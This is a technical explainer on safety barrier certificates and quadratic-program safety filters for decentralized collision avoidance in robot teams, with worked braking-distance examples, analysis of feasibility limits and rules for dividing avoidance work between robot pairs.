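# Safety barrier certificates for decentralized collision avoidance among many robots

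## Safe sets, barrier functions and safety filters

A safety barrier certificate is a mathematical condition on the commands that a robot's controller issues. As long as the commands satisfy it, the robot does not collide, whatever its task. Control engineers developed the underlying theory for single machines, such as cars and walking robots, then extended it to teams in which each robot checks the condition only against nearby robots.

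*Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) simulates twenty mobile robots spaced evenly around a circle, each with the task of driving to the spot directly opposite. They chose this case because it is so prone to collisions. Every straight path runs through the centre, so if the robots simply carry out their tasks, all twenty meet there. The problem is to guarantee that no two robots ever touch.

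Engineers commonly design the task controller carefully, then add a hand-made avoidance routine that takes over when two robots come too close. This works while the room is fairly empty. Wang and colleagues point out that as the number of robots grows, the avoidance routine runs most of the time and the robots stop making progress on their tasks. They wanted a method that interferes only when a collision is imminent and is proven to be safe.

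### The barrier condition

The *state* of a system, written x, is the list of numbers that describes it at one instant: for a robot team, the position and velocity of every robot. The *command*, written u, is what the controllers can choose at that instant, such as a velocity or an acceleration. The theory covers systems of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f describes how the state drifts by itself and g how the command acts on it.

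The *safe set* is the set of states that the robots must never leave. A *barrier function* h assigns each state x a number h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The safe set is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it stays in it for all later time. To prevent collisions permanently, a designer has to choose commands that make the safe set forward invariant.

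Mitio Nagumo gave the basic test for invariance in a 1942 paper in German, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. For a smooth h whose slope does not vanish on the boundary, the set is invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every boundary point. A controller that applies only this test need not act until the state reaches the boundary, and then it must act abruptly. Requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere would be far too strict, because a robot five metres from a wall could never move to four metres from it.

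The modern condition lies between the two:

dh/dt ≥ −κ(h)

Here κ is a strictly increasing rate function with κ(0) = 0. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks as h decreases and is zero at h = 0. The safety margin can therefore shrink but cannot become negative. The simplest choice, κ(h) = γh for a positive constant γ, gives the exponentially decaying bound h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt). Wang and colleagues use κ(h) = γh³, which gives h(t) ≥ 1/√(2γt + 1/h(0)²). If h(0) > 0, both bounds stay positive for all time.

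If noise or a modelling error pushes the state slightly outside the safe set, h becomes negative and −κ(h) becomes positive. The condition then requires h to increase, which moves the state back towards the safe set.

A barrier function is a *control barrier function* if, at every state in question, some permitted command satisfies the condition. A controller that always picks such commands keeps the system safe, provided the commands are Lipschitz continuous in the state, which rules out jumps. Ames, Coogan and colleagues explain in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) that the converse also holds under mild assumptions. If any controller can keep a closed and bounded safe set invariant, then the function h that describes the set is a control barrier function on it. The condition therefore does not exclude such sets that another control method could keep safe.

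A robot driving straight at a wall shows the condition at work. Let h be the distance to the wall minus whatever clearance the designer wants, and let the command u be the robot's speed towards the wall. Then dh/dt = −u, and with κ(h) = γh the condition becomes

u ≤ γh

This is a speed limit proportional to the remaining margin. If γ = 1 per second and the task controller commands 1 metre per second, the robot keeps that speed until the margin falls to 1 metre. It then slows as it advances, and three seconds later it has about 5 centimetres of margin left, which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. With γ = 5 the robot keeps its full speed until the margin is 20 centimetres, but then it must begin to slow five times as hard. The choice of κ thus determines how early and how gently the filter intervenes. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based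 Control Barrier Functions*, value barrier methods for industrial use partly for this adjustability, since the older filters they build on typically intervene only at the boundary of the set.

### The safety filter

A task controller has its own idea of what the robot should do. Its output is the *nominal command*, û, which ignores collisions. The *safety filter* sits between the task controller and the motors and solves a small optimization problem at every control step:

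minimize ‖u − û‖² over the permitted commands u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −κ(h) for every barrier function h

The problem is to find the safe command closest to the nominal one. This is a *quadratic program*, meaning that it minimizes a quadratic quantity subject to linear conditions. The conditions are linear because the state is known at any given instant, and dh/dt depends on the command only through the term g(x)u. Each condition divides the space of commands along a straight line (or a plane, in more dimensions) and allows only the commands on one side. Standard software solves such problems in milliseconds.

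If the nominal command already satisfies every condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. This follows from the objective: ‖u − û‖² is zero at u = û and positive everywhere else, so û is the minimum whenever it is allowed. When a single condition rules û out and there are no other limits, the answer has a closed form. Write the condition as a·u ≥ b. The filter then outputs

u = û + a(b − a·û)/‖a‖²

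which moves û straight to the nearest point of the dividing line and no further. For the robot at the wall the two cases together amount to u = min(û, γh): the robot drives at the speed its task asks for or at the speed limit, whichever is lower.

The safety proof does not depend on the task. Designers can replace the task controller, even with a bad one, and the guarantee holds as long as the filtered command still varies smoothly enough. The guarantee does not cover whether a robot reaches its goal, so a robot that halts forever counts as safe. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), a paper on assembling controllers from parts, still uses the same definition and quadratic program, with κ(h) = γh.

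### Robots commanded by acceleration

The wall example assumed that a robot can change its speed instantly. If robots could stop instantly, avoiding collisions would hardly be a problem. Real robots cannot, so Wang and colleagues model each one as a *double integrator*, in which the command is an acceleration.

A barrier function built from position alone does not work when the command is an acceleration. Its rate of change is −v, where v is the current speed towards the wall. The command does not appear in the resulting safety condition, so either every command satisfies it or none does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters, points out that even unlimited actuators therefore do not help.

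Suppose the robot has h = 1 metre of margin, moves at v = 2 metres per second and can brake at up to α = 1 metre per second squared. It needs v²/2α = 2 metres to stop, so a crash is already unavoidable. The position-only condition, v ≤ γh, doesn't depend on the acceleration command, so the filter can't use it to choose one. With γ = 3 every command satisfies the condition, even full acceleration, while with γ = 1 no command does, not even full braking.

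The remedy is to put velocity into the barrier. A robot with margin d can still stop in time exactly when v ≤ √(2αd), which suggests

h = √(2αd) − v

Now dh/dt contains the acceleration, which the filter can choose. Inside the safe set, full braking always satisfies the condition because it never makes h decrease. The safe set now excludes every state in which the robot is not yet touching the wall but can no longer avoid touching it. The same reasoning applies to the speed at which two moving robots approach each other.

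The stopping-distance argument is a special case of a general method that Ames and colleagues describe in their 2019 overview. The barrier function is the smallest margin the system would ever reach if it immediately began a chosen evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving. This margin is hard to compute for complicated machines. An earlier construction handles position-only barriers more directly, but it assumes unlimited commands. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) considered the design of such barriers under command limits an open question in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*.

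### From verification to robot teams

Barrier certificates began as a way to check finished designs. In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), Prajna and Jadbabaie looked for a function B that is positive on all unsafe states, zero or negative on all starting states, and never increasing where it equals zero. If such a function exists, no trajectory can get from a starting state to an unsafe one, since B would have to increase through zero. (The sign is the reverse of the sign used for h.) The method avoids computing the set of all states the system might reach, which is often intractable. A later paper, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, extended the method to random disturbances, where it gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

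Verification can show whether a given controller is safe, but it does not supply one. The first versions for systems with commands still required that some command keep h from falling at all, the overly strict demand described above. In 2014 Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada relaxed this requirement and put the result into a quadratic program in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*. Their barrier B grows to infinity at the boundary, and they allowed it to rise at a rate of up to γ/B, which is large when the system is far from danger and shrinks toward zero as it gets close. For B = 1/h, this condition is equivalent to dh/dt ≥ −γh³.

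Their test case was a simulation of one car following another. The distance in metres had to be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour, so 50 metres at 100 km/h. Holding the driver's chosen speed was a soft goal, which the program could relax whenever it conflicted with the distance rule. Ames, Xu and colleagues later developed the version written in terms of h itself, which avoids values that grow without bound near the boundary and remains defined outside the safe set.

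*Control Barrier Certificates for Safe Swarm Behavior* (Borrmann, Wang and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to robot teams, using double-integrator models and tests on real robots. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) extended it further to teams that mix agile and cumbersome robots. A 2017 journal paper by Wang, Ames and Egerstedt collected and generalized this work, and most later work on teams builds on it.

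For a team, the condition that keeps one particular pair of robots apart is a *pairwise certificate*, and there are two ways to enforce all of them. In the *centralized* version one computer knows every robot's state and solves a single quadratic program for the whole team. With N robots in a plane, that program has 2N unknowns and N(N − 1)/2 pairwise conditions: 40 unknowns and 190 conditions for the twenty robots on the circle, 200 and 4,950 for a hundred. In the *decentralized* version each robot solves its own program with two unknowns, the components of its own acceleration, and takes on a fixed part of each pairwise condition. Either version can skip pairs too far apart to matter. Wang and colleagues timed both on a laptop, with distant pairs left out:

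| Computation time per step | 20 robots | 60 robots | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 11.8 ms | 28.8 ms | 238.3 ms |
| Decentralized | 6.00 ms | 5.99 ms | 8.05 ms |

The decentralized computation time barely grows with the total number of robots, because it depends on how many others fit around each robot. Without a coordinator, however, robots must start avoiding each other earlier. In the simulations, they moved much more slowly near one another and took longer to cross the circle, though the comparison is rough because the robots in the decentralized run also had differing controller settings. On hardware, eight small wheeled Khepera robots using the decentralized filter swapped places in a cramped space without colliding. This demonstration doesn't provide a failure rate, and the case for the method rests on the proof.

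### What the guarantee assumes

The proof has premises, and the guarantees for robot teams depend on all of them.

1. The model is right. The filter computes dh/dt from f and g, and if the real robot responds differently the computed value is wrong. The Khepera robots, for instance, are not double integrators; an extra layer of control made them behave approximately like ones. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system still keeps to a somewhat enlarged version of the safe set. That is reassuring only if the designer has left room for the enlargement.

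2. The robots start safe. Forward invariance is a statement about systems that begin inside the set. From outside, the condition pushes the state back towards the set, but two robots may collide on the way.

3. Each robot has accurate information about its own state and its neighbours'. The formulas take exact positions and velocities. Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2019), in *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates*, replace the certainty of the guarantee with a probability when measurements and motion are uncertain.

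4. The filter has a solution. Each pairwise condition may be satisfiable by itself while no permitted acceleration satisfies all of them together, in which case the filter is *infeasible*. This is still a live research problem even for a single machine: Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, work out where safety conditions and actuator limits conflict, for systems with linear dynamics.

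5. The neighbours do their part. The decentralized theorem of Wang and colleagues holds if *every* robot in the team obeys its own conditions. The parts add up to the full pairwise certificate only when both robots of the pair deliver theirs, and a robot that does exactly what its own filter requires can still end up in a collision with one that does not.

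## The certificate for two robots that cannot stop at once

Two robots approaching each other can both brake, whereas a robot approaching a wall has only its own braking to rely on. Whether the two robots can stop before colliding depends on how fast the gap between them is closing and how hard they can accelerate away from each other. Wang and colleagues built their 2017 barrier function from these two quantities.

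### From braking distance to a barrier function

Let d be the distance between the centres of robots i and j, and let Ds be the *safety distance*, the smallest value of d that the designer allows. Robot i can accelerate at up to αi and robot j at up to αj. The *closing speed* w is the rate at which d shrinks, so it is negative when the robots are moving apart. Only the part of their relative velocity along the line between them counts towards w, because the sideways part does not by itself bring them closer.

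Suppose that both robots now accelerate away from each other as hard as they can. With A short for αi + αj, the closing speed falls by A every second and reaches zero after w/A seconds. In that time the robots come w²/2A closer. They stay safe if the distance that remains is at least Ds:

d − w²/2A ≥ Ds

For robots that are approaching each other, this is the same as w ≤ √(2A(d − Ds)). The right-hand side is the highest closing speed from which the pair can still stop in time. The barrier function is the amount by which the actual closing speed stays below it:

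h = √(2A(d − Ds)) − w

The rate of change of d is −w, so this is the same formula as for the wall, with the two robots' combined braking in place of one robot's and their speed of approach in place of the single robot's speed. When the robots move apart, w is negative and h is positive, so the pair is safe at any distance above Ds.

Older methods for avoiding fixed obstacles brake a robot to a standstill, but two moving robots only need to bring their relative speed to zero. Two robots driving in convoy at the same speed have w = 0, so one may follow the other at little more than the safety distance. The leader then cannot brake freely, because braking would create a closing speed, so the pairwise certificate restricts the leader as well as the follower.

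In this derivation, "braking" means accelerating away from the other robot, so a robot being approached from behind brakes by speeding up. Wang and colleagues include the acceleration limits in the quadratic program but not the speed limits. If a faster robot approaches from behind a slower one that is already at its top speed, the slower one cannot speed up, and only the faster one can brake. The formula assumes that both can, so a designer who mixes fast and slow robots has to account for this separately.

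The same formula covers obstacles, which Wang and colleagues treat as robots without commands. For a round obstacle of radius R that stands still or moves at constant velocity, they replace A with αi and the safety distance with Ds/2 + R.

### Why a quadratic program is enough

The filter needs dh/dt as a function of the commands. Let n be the unit vector pointing from robot j to robot i, and let s be the sideways part of the relative speed. Differentiating h gives

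dh/dt = n·(ui − uj) + s²/d − Aw/√(2A(d − Ds))

The first term is the *separating acceleration*, the part of the two commands that pushes the robots apart along the line between them. The second comes from geometry: two robots that pass each other sideways drift apart even if neither accelerates. The third is the speed at which the permitted closing speed shrinks as the gap does. Putting this into the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −γh³, where the constant γ is the *gain*, and moving everything except the commands to the right gives

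n·(ui − uj) ≥ Aw/√(2A(d − Ds)) − s²/d − γh³

The right-hand side depends only on the current positions and velocities and on fixed settings, so at any instant it is a known number. The commands ui and uj appear only on the left, and only in products with the known vector n. The condition is therefore linear in both commands and can be used as a constraint in a quadratic program.

A single pair of robots can always satisfy the constraint. Inside the safe set, w is at most √(2A(d − Ds)), so the first term on the right-hand side is at most A, and the other two terms only reduce the requirement. The required separating acceleration therefore never exceeds A, which the two robots can produce together.

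The square root in the formula is defined only for d ≥ Ds. If two robots are at least that far apart but closing slightly too fast, h is negative and the condition pushes the pair back towards the safe set. But if measurement noise puts them a centimetre inside the safety distance, h is undefined and the designer needs another rule.

### A worked example

If two robots with a safety distance of 0.5 metres drive straight at each other, each at 1 metre per second and able to accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared, then A = 2, w = 2 and s = 0.

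The pair needs w²/2A = 4/4 = 1 metre to stop, so the smallest safe distance under the certificate is 1.5 metres. If the robots are any closer, braking straight back comes too late. They might still get past each other by swerving to opposite sides, but the barrier does not rely on that.

At 2.5 metres the highest safe closing speed is √(4 × 2) ≈ 2.83 metres per second, so h ≈ 2.83 − 2 = 0.83. With gain 1 the condition allows h to fall at a rate of 0.83³ ≈ 0.57. If the robots kept their speed, h would fall at 2 × 2/2.83 ≈ 1.41. The difference, about 0.85 metres per second squared, is the separating acceleration the pair must produce. The certificate fixes only this total, so either robot could supply all of it or the two could split it.

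The table repeats the calculation at other distances, with both robots moving at 1 metre per second. A negative entry means the robots may still accelerate towards each other at that combined rate. Their combined acceleration cannot exceed 2, so an entry of −2 or below would not restrict them.

| Distance | h | Required separating acceleration, gain 1 | The same, gain 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 1.46 | −1.98 | no restriction |
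| 3.0 m | 1.16 | −0.31 | no restriction |
| 2.5 m | 0.83 | 0.85 | no restriction |
| 2.0 m | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 m | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At 1.5 metres, both gains require the robots to brake as hard as they can. The gain affects only how the required braking increases before that point. If both robots' task controllers command a constant speed, the filter first changes a command at about 2.9 metres with gain 1 and at about 2.2 metres with gain 8. As with the wall, a higher gain makes the robots brake later and harder, which is riskier for real robots with slow motors or delayed measurements.

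The importance of stopping distance depends on how hard the robots can brake. MathWorks' *Enforce Barrier Certificate Constraints for Collision-Free Robots*, a worked example in the documentation of a commercial control toolbox, also uses two double integrators, with velocities up to 2 metres per second and accelerations up to 10 metres per second squared along each axis. If two such robots approach head-on along an axis at top speed, they close at 4 metres per second but need only 0.4 metres between them to stop.

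### How far a robot has to look

Each robot in a team of a hundred could collide with ninety-nine others, but most are too far away to matter. Wang and colleagues prove that a robot can ignore all robots outside a certain radius without weakening the safety guarantee. They prove this by comparing the fastest rate at which h can fall with the rate the condition permits.

In the example, let both robots have a top speed of 1 metre per second. They can then close at no more than 2 metres per second, and their combined acceleration towards each other is at most 2 metres per second squared. This acceleration lowers h by at most 2 per second. When the robots are more than 1.5 metres apart, the shrinking gap lowers h by at most another 2 per second, so h falls no faster than 4 per second in total. The condition permits h to fall at a rate of γh³, which for a gain of 1 reaches 4 when h = ∛4 ≈ 1.59.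 Because the closing speed is at most 2, h is at least √(4(d − 0.5)) − 2, which exceeds 1.59 once d is larger than about 3.7 metres. Beyond that distance the pair satisfies its condition whatever either robot does, so the filter does not need to check it.

The general formula for the radius of robot i's neighbourhood is

D = Ds + (∛(2(αi + αmax)/γ) + βi + βmax)² / (2(αi + αmin))

where βi is the robot's own top speed, βmax the highest top speed in the team, and αmin and αmax the smallest and largest acceleration limits. With gain 8 the example gives about 2.5 metres instead of 3.7. A designer can thus shrink the neighbourhood to fit within the range of the robots' sensors by raising γ, but only up to a point. However high the gain, the radius in the example stays above 1.5 metres, the distance that the pair needs in order to stop from top speed.

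The estimate is somewhat generous, since it adds up worst cases that do not quite occur together. A direct calculation for the example at gain 1 gives 3.5 metres. However, Wang and colleagues limit speed and acceleration along each axis separately, while their proof treats the same numbers as limits on the total, which can make the radius too small when limits apply per axis. A robot driving at 1 metre per second along both axes moves diagonally at 1.41 metres per second. If the example's limits applied per axis, the closing speed could reach 2.8 metres per second, and the same argument would give a radius of about 5.6 metres at gain 1. The theorem holds for limits on total speed and acceleration, which the example assumes. Anyone who sets limits per axis should enter the diagonal values.

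The radius also depends on the robot. In their 2016 paper on mixed teams, Wang and colleagues give each robot its own gain and limits, so one robot in a pair may have the other in its neighbourhood while the other still ignores it. Their theorem shows that the pair remains safe in this case too.

### From one pair to a team

The team's safe set consists of all states in which every pair is safe, meaning that every pairwise h is zero or positive. Each pair contributes one linear condition, and the filter may use only commands that satisfy all these conditions and the acceleration limits. Wang and colleagues' theorem for the centralized version follows directly. If the team starts in the safe set and its commands always satisfy every pairwise certificate, no pair leaves its own safe set, so no two robots come closer than Ds.

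The theorem is conditional, and its condition can always be met for one pair of robots but not always for three. A pair can always produce the acceleration that its certificate requires, but only because the formula assumes that both robots can brake fully. A robot between two others may not be able to meet the requirements of both pairs, because it cannot back away from both neighbors at once.

*Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) proves this. In the example, one robot is at rest while two others approach it from opposite sides at 0.2 metres per second, each 51.6 centimetres away. Each pair needs 1 centimetre to stop if both of its robots accelerate apart, and it has 1.6 centimetres before it reaches the 50-centimetre minimum, so every pairwise h is positive. But the middle robot can accelerate away from one neighbour only by accelerating towards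 the other, and without its help an outer robot needs 2 centimetres to stop. Dodging sideways is not enough either, because no robot can shift by more than about 2 centimetres in the 0.2 seconds available. At least one pair will therefore end up closer than 50 centimetres.

The same paper shows that no fixed reserve of braking solves this problem for teams of every size. If the barrier assumes only a fraction θ of the robots' true braking and leaves the rest in reserve, a row of more than 1 + 1/θ robots can get into a state where every pairwise h is positive but a collision is unavoidable. Four robots are enough when θ is 1/2, and twelve are enough when θ is 1/10.

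So a team in which every pair passes its own test may already be unable to avoid a collision. This does not contradict the 2017 theorem, which applies only while the filter can find a permitted command, because in such a state the filter eventually finds none. But the pairwise barriers alone do not describe the states from which a whole team can stay safe. Wang and colleagues knew that the set of permitted commands can become empty as the team grows, and their paper adds a braking variant for that case.

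### Robots that are not double integrators

The braking-distance formula assumes that the command is an acceleration. A quadrotor, a small helicopter with four propellers, must tilt to accelerate sideways, and its motors can change the tilt only by first making the craft rotate. Its commands therefore act on the fourth derivative of position, two derivatives higher than in a double integrator.

*Safe Certificate-Based Maneuvers for Teams of Quadrotors Using Differential Flatness* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) extends the certificate to quadrotors. It relies on differential flatness, which means that a quadrotor's path and heading, together with their derivatives, determine its tilt, rotation and motor thrust. The filter can therefore correct a planned path in space, and a later step converts the corrected path into motor commands, provided that the path is smooth enough.

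The barrier function changes as well. A quadrotor cannot fly directly above another, because the air from its propellers can make the lower craft unstable or even bring it down. Each craft therefore gets a box-shaped safe region with rounded edges, stretched vertically:

h = (Δx)⁴ + (Δy)⁴ + (Δz/c)⁴ − Ds⁴

Here Δx, Δy and Δz are the differences in position, and c is the stretch factor. The team measured c by flying one quadrotor over another and noting the separation at which the lower one became unstable.

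This h contains only positions, which made the filter useless for a ground robot. The remedy here is to constrain the sum of the fourth derivative of h, where the command first appears, and weighted multiples of h and its first three derivatives. This condition is again linear in the command, so a quadratic program still suffices. However, for the guarantee to hold, the craft must now start far enough apart and also have initial velocities, accelerations and rates of change of acceleration that meet certain conditions.

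Wang and colleagues proved that some command for the quadrotors always satisfies every pairwise condition at once, a guarantee that the ground robots' certificate lacks. But the proof allows commands of any size, and the conflict among three robots in a row arises because their accelerations are limited. The team handles real motors' limits in a separate step, by adjusting how fast the quadrotors follow the planned path. They flew the system on five palm-sized quadrotors.

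### What the 2017 tests add to the proof

In the main simulation, each of the twenty robots on a circle ran a simple task controller that pulled it towards its goal in proportion to the remaining distance and damped its speed. All twenty reached the opposite side without a collision under both the centralized and the decentralized filter. The published snapshots end at time step 1,000 for the centralized run and 5,000 for the decentralized run, which gives a rough idea of how much longer the decentralized run took.

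The simulated robots are exact double integrators with perfect knowledge of each other's positions and velocities, so the runs meet the theorem's premises about the model and information by construction. A collision would have pointed to a programming error, too coarse a time step, or a moment when no command was permitted. The simulation tested whether the filter would find a permitted command throughout a very crowded crossing and whether the robots would still arrive, and both happened. One symmetrical arrangement is little evidence of how often they would happen in others, and the same paper describes how robots under the filter can block each other and stop permanently.

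In a smaller simulation, with two robots and a safety distance of 0.4 metres, the filter altered the commands for a total of 4.5 seconds. A relaxed variant of the certificate altered them for less time, and the braking variant for longer.

The computing times are more generally relevant. Two robots that close at 2 metres per second, as in the running example, would come 48 centimetres closer during the 238 milliseconds of a centralized step for a hundred robots, which is almost the whole safety distance. They would come only 1.6 centimetres closer during the 8 milliseconds of a decentralized step. The proof assumes that commands change continuously, which steps of 238 milliseconds approximate poorly. These times cover only computation, and a central computer would also have to collect a hundred positions and send out a hundred commands.

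The decentralized computing time stays low because a neighbourhood can hold only a limited number of robots. Wang and colleagues put the worst case at D²/Ds² robots, rounded up, which in the example comes to 56 at gain 1 and 25 at gain 8. This formula is too low. When D equals Ds, it allows one neighbour, but six robots fit around a seventh at exactly the safety distance. The densest packing holds about 3.6 times as many robots as the formula gives, so the worst case is nearer 200 neighbours at gain 1 and 90 at gain 8. The conclusion still holds because the number doesn't depend on the size of the team, but a very dense team would need more computing per robot than the paper estimates.

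In the hardware test with eight Khepera robots, overhead camera snapshots show the filter active at 6 and 8 seconds and the robots' exchange of places complete at 15 seconds. In a second experiment, five robots drove in formation behind a leader past fixed obstacles. The formation lost its shape near the obstacles, but no robot hit anything.

Unlike the simulation, these runs also test the approximation of wheeled robots as double integrators, which was good enough for small robots on a laboratory floor. Wang and colleagues do not report repeated trials, a count of near misses or a comparison with another avoidance method on the same task. They also do not test the filter with measurements from the robots' own sensors. In the 2016 hardware test, a motion-capture system tracked the robots' positions. Every robot in these experiments ran the filter, so the experiments did not test whether a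 robot could avoid another that was not avoiding it.

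## How two robots divide the work of avoiding each other

The pairwise certificate sets how much separating acceleration two robots must produce together, such as 0.85 metres per second squared at 2.5 metres in the running example, but not how to divide it between them. The condition depends on both robots' commands, yet in a decentralized team the robots solve their programs at the same moment, so neither has the other's command when it computes its own.

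Designers divide the safety condition between the two robots in advance, and each robot must satisfy its share by itself. A robot can't rely on measuring its neighbour's latest acceleration, because by then the neighbour has already chosen a new one. If it prepared for the worst case at a distance of 2.5 metres, in which the neighbour accelerates towards it at 1 metre per second squared, it would have to brake at 1.85 metres per second squared, almost twice its limit. And if each robot left the braking to the other, neither would brake.

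### Why the shares must add up to one

Let r be the separating acceleration that the certificate requires from the pair. Let bi be robot i's acceleration away from robot j, and bj robot j's acceleration away from robot i. The joint condition is

bi + bj ≥ r

Give robot i the share σi and robot j the share σj, so that they enforce

bi ≥ σi r and bj ≥ σj r

Each of these conditions contains only one robot's command. Adding them gives

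bi + bj ≥ (σi + σj) r

If the shares are *complementary* (σi + σj = 1), the two robots' constraints add up to the joint condition, and the pair stays in its safe set as it would under a central computer.

However, the split conditions are stricter than the joint one. Suppose that at 2.5 metres robot j's task already makes it brake at 1 metre per second squared. The pair needs only 0.85, so a central filter would leave both commands unchanged. With half shares, robot i must still brake at 0.42, because it cannot rely on robot j's braking.

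The proof fails if the robots disagree about their shares. Suppose a rule gives 70% of the work to the more agile robot, and each robot's software classifies the other as more agile. Each then takes 30%, so at a distance of 2.5 metres their combined braking is 0.51 metres per second squared instead of the required 0.85. If both task controllers keep commanding 1 metre per second and the gain is 1, the pair leaves its safe set at a distance of about 70 centimetres. The robots are still closing at about 0.45 metres per second when they reach the 50-centimetre minimum, and even full braking from there leaves them about 5 centimetres too close. Each robot satisfies its own condition exactly until the last 3 centimetres before the minimum.

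Shares that add up to more than one don't cause this harm while r is positive, because the robots only separate harder than they need to. But beyond about 2.9 metres, r is negative and the robots may accelerate towards each other, so a larger share gives a robot more freedom rather than more work. The published rules differ in whether they divide the work or the freedom, so "a larger share" can mean opposite things in different papers.

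### Half each

Splitting the work of avoidance equally is an older idea than barrier certificates for robot teams, and comes from work on *velocity obstacles*. A neighbour's velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would make a robot collide with it if the neighbour kept its present course. If two robots both steer completely out of each other's velocity obstacle, their old courses become free again, so both turn back, and they can keep swerving in and out. Jur van den Berg and colleagues' reciprocal velocity obstacles avoid this by having each robot make half of the correction. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024) note in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* that optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, a popular successor, makes the same assumption, and that later versions adjusted the shares by rules of thumb, by the robots' states, or to minimize each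 robot's deviation from its preferred velocity.

The 2015 barrier certificates of Borrmann and colleagues also divided the work equally. An equal split has a practical advantage over more refined rules because each robot knows its share without any information about its neighbour, so the two cannot disagree about it.

An equal split works badly for robots of different ability. In their 2016 paper on mixed teams, Wang and colleagues ran small Khepera robots, which could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, alongside a larger Magellan Pro that managed only 0.5. When such a pair approaches head-on and reaches the boundary of its safe set, the certificate requires their full combined acceleration of 2.5. Half of that is 1.25, two and a half times the Magellan's limit, so its filter has no solution.

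### In proportion to braking power

Wang and colleagues solve this by giving robot i the share αi/(αi + αj), its own acceleration limit divided by the sum of both robots' limits. At the boundary, each robot must then use exactly its limit, with the Khepera contributing 2.0 (80%) and the Magellan 0.5 (20%). No other division works there, because a larger share would push either robot past its limit. The proportional rule thus follows from the stopping-distance formula, which assumes that both robots brake as hard as they can.

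In a simulation of six robots swapping places across a circle, the small robots did most of the avoiding. Their acceleration limit was twice that of the large robot, which slowed but kept to its own path. Similarly, when three Kheperas and the Magellan swapped places across a rectangle in a hardware test, the Kheperas turned aside and the Magellan kept going. These are single demonstrations, and Wang and colleagues do not compare them with dividing the work equally on the same task.

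The rule requires a robot to know its neighbour's acceleration limit, which it cannot infer from position and velocity. Wang and colleagues prove that an estimate is sufficient if it does not exceed the true limit. If each robot in the running example underestimates the other's limit as 0.5 instead of 1, each computes a share of 1/1.5, or two thirds, so together they do more than the certificate requires. They also assume weaker combined braking, so they begin to slow earlier. Each robot therefore starts with a low estimate and raises it towards the highest acceleration it has measured from its neighbour, which cannot exceed the true limit if the measurements are accurate.

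That condition matters because the update rule can raise a guess but never lower it, so a burst of measurement noise could push the guess above the true limit and leave it there. Overestimates are the dangerous kind of error because, when both robots overestimate each other's limits, their shares add up to less than one.

The same paper also lets each robot have its own gain γ, so designers can set priorities without changing the shares. Adding the two conditions yields the joint condition with a weighted average of the two gains, so the pair remains safe. In the running example, if robot i has gain 1 and robot j has gain 8, then at 2.5 metres robot i must already brake at 0.42, while robot j's condition does not yet restrict it. Both must still brake fully at the boundary of the safe set, so the gains only determine which robot gives way first. Wang and colleagues suggest using different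 gains for cases such as an ambulance in traffic. In their two-robot simulation, the robot with the larger gain drove straight to its goal and the other went around it.

### By what a robot can do in the needed direction

A single acceleration limit describes a wheeled robot poorly. A car may brake hard but cannot move sideways, which a particular encounter may require. In *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider teams made up of five kinds of robot: double integrators, two versions of robots that can turn on the spot, car-like robots, and car-like robots that can only drive forwards.

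To write one pairwise condition for all of them, they describe each steered robot by a point 10 or 20 centimetres ahead of its reference position. That point can immediately move in any direction, because turning the robot swings the point sideways. Their proof is the addition argument above, and it relies on the same premises as the original certificates.

The rule for dividing the work has two stages. Each robot gets a score for how strongly it can accelerate towards the velocity its task requires, and its provisional share of the work is its score divided by the sum of both scores. The robot with the higher score therefore does more of the avoiding, on the reasoning that a robot that can quickly resume its course loses little by leaving it.

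The rule then *clips* the share to the range the two robots can physically achieve. Suppose a pair must produce 2 metres per second squared of separating acceleration, and along the line between them a forward-only robot can supply 0.4 and its neighbour 1.8. The forward-only robot can take at most 0.4/2, or 20%, and must take at least 10% because its neighbour can cover only 90%. If its provisional share is 50%, clipping reduces it to 20%. When the two robots together cannot meet the demand, the rule assigns half to each.

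A robot's score scales with the gap between its intended and actual velocity, so a robot moving exactly as intended scores zero, however agile it is. If two such robots meet, the formula gives each a share of zero. One must then take the remainder by convention, and both must know which. To compute the scores, the robots also need each other's intended velocity and limits, which is far more information than the half share requires. Kim and colleagues leave uncertain perception and models to later work.

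In simulated tests of the method, robots drove between random points in a square of 11 by 11 metres at up to 1 metre per second. Each team size had 50 trials of at most 50 simulated seconds. The table gives the percentage of robots that reached their goals and, after the slash, the average number of times per trial that a pair came closer than its safety distance.

| Method | 10 robots | 20 robots | 30 robots |
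|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 97.4% / 0.1 | 94.7% / 1.2 | 89.6% / 5.1 |
| No filter, strong pull to the goal | 94.2% / 4.3 | 90.9% / 22.7 | 87.1% / 59.7 |
| No filter, weak pull to the goal | 46.2% / 0.0 | 22.5% / 0.1 | 15.5% / 1.0 |
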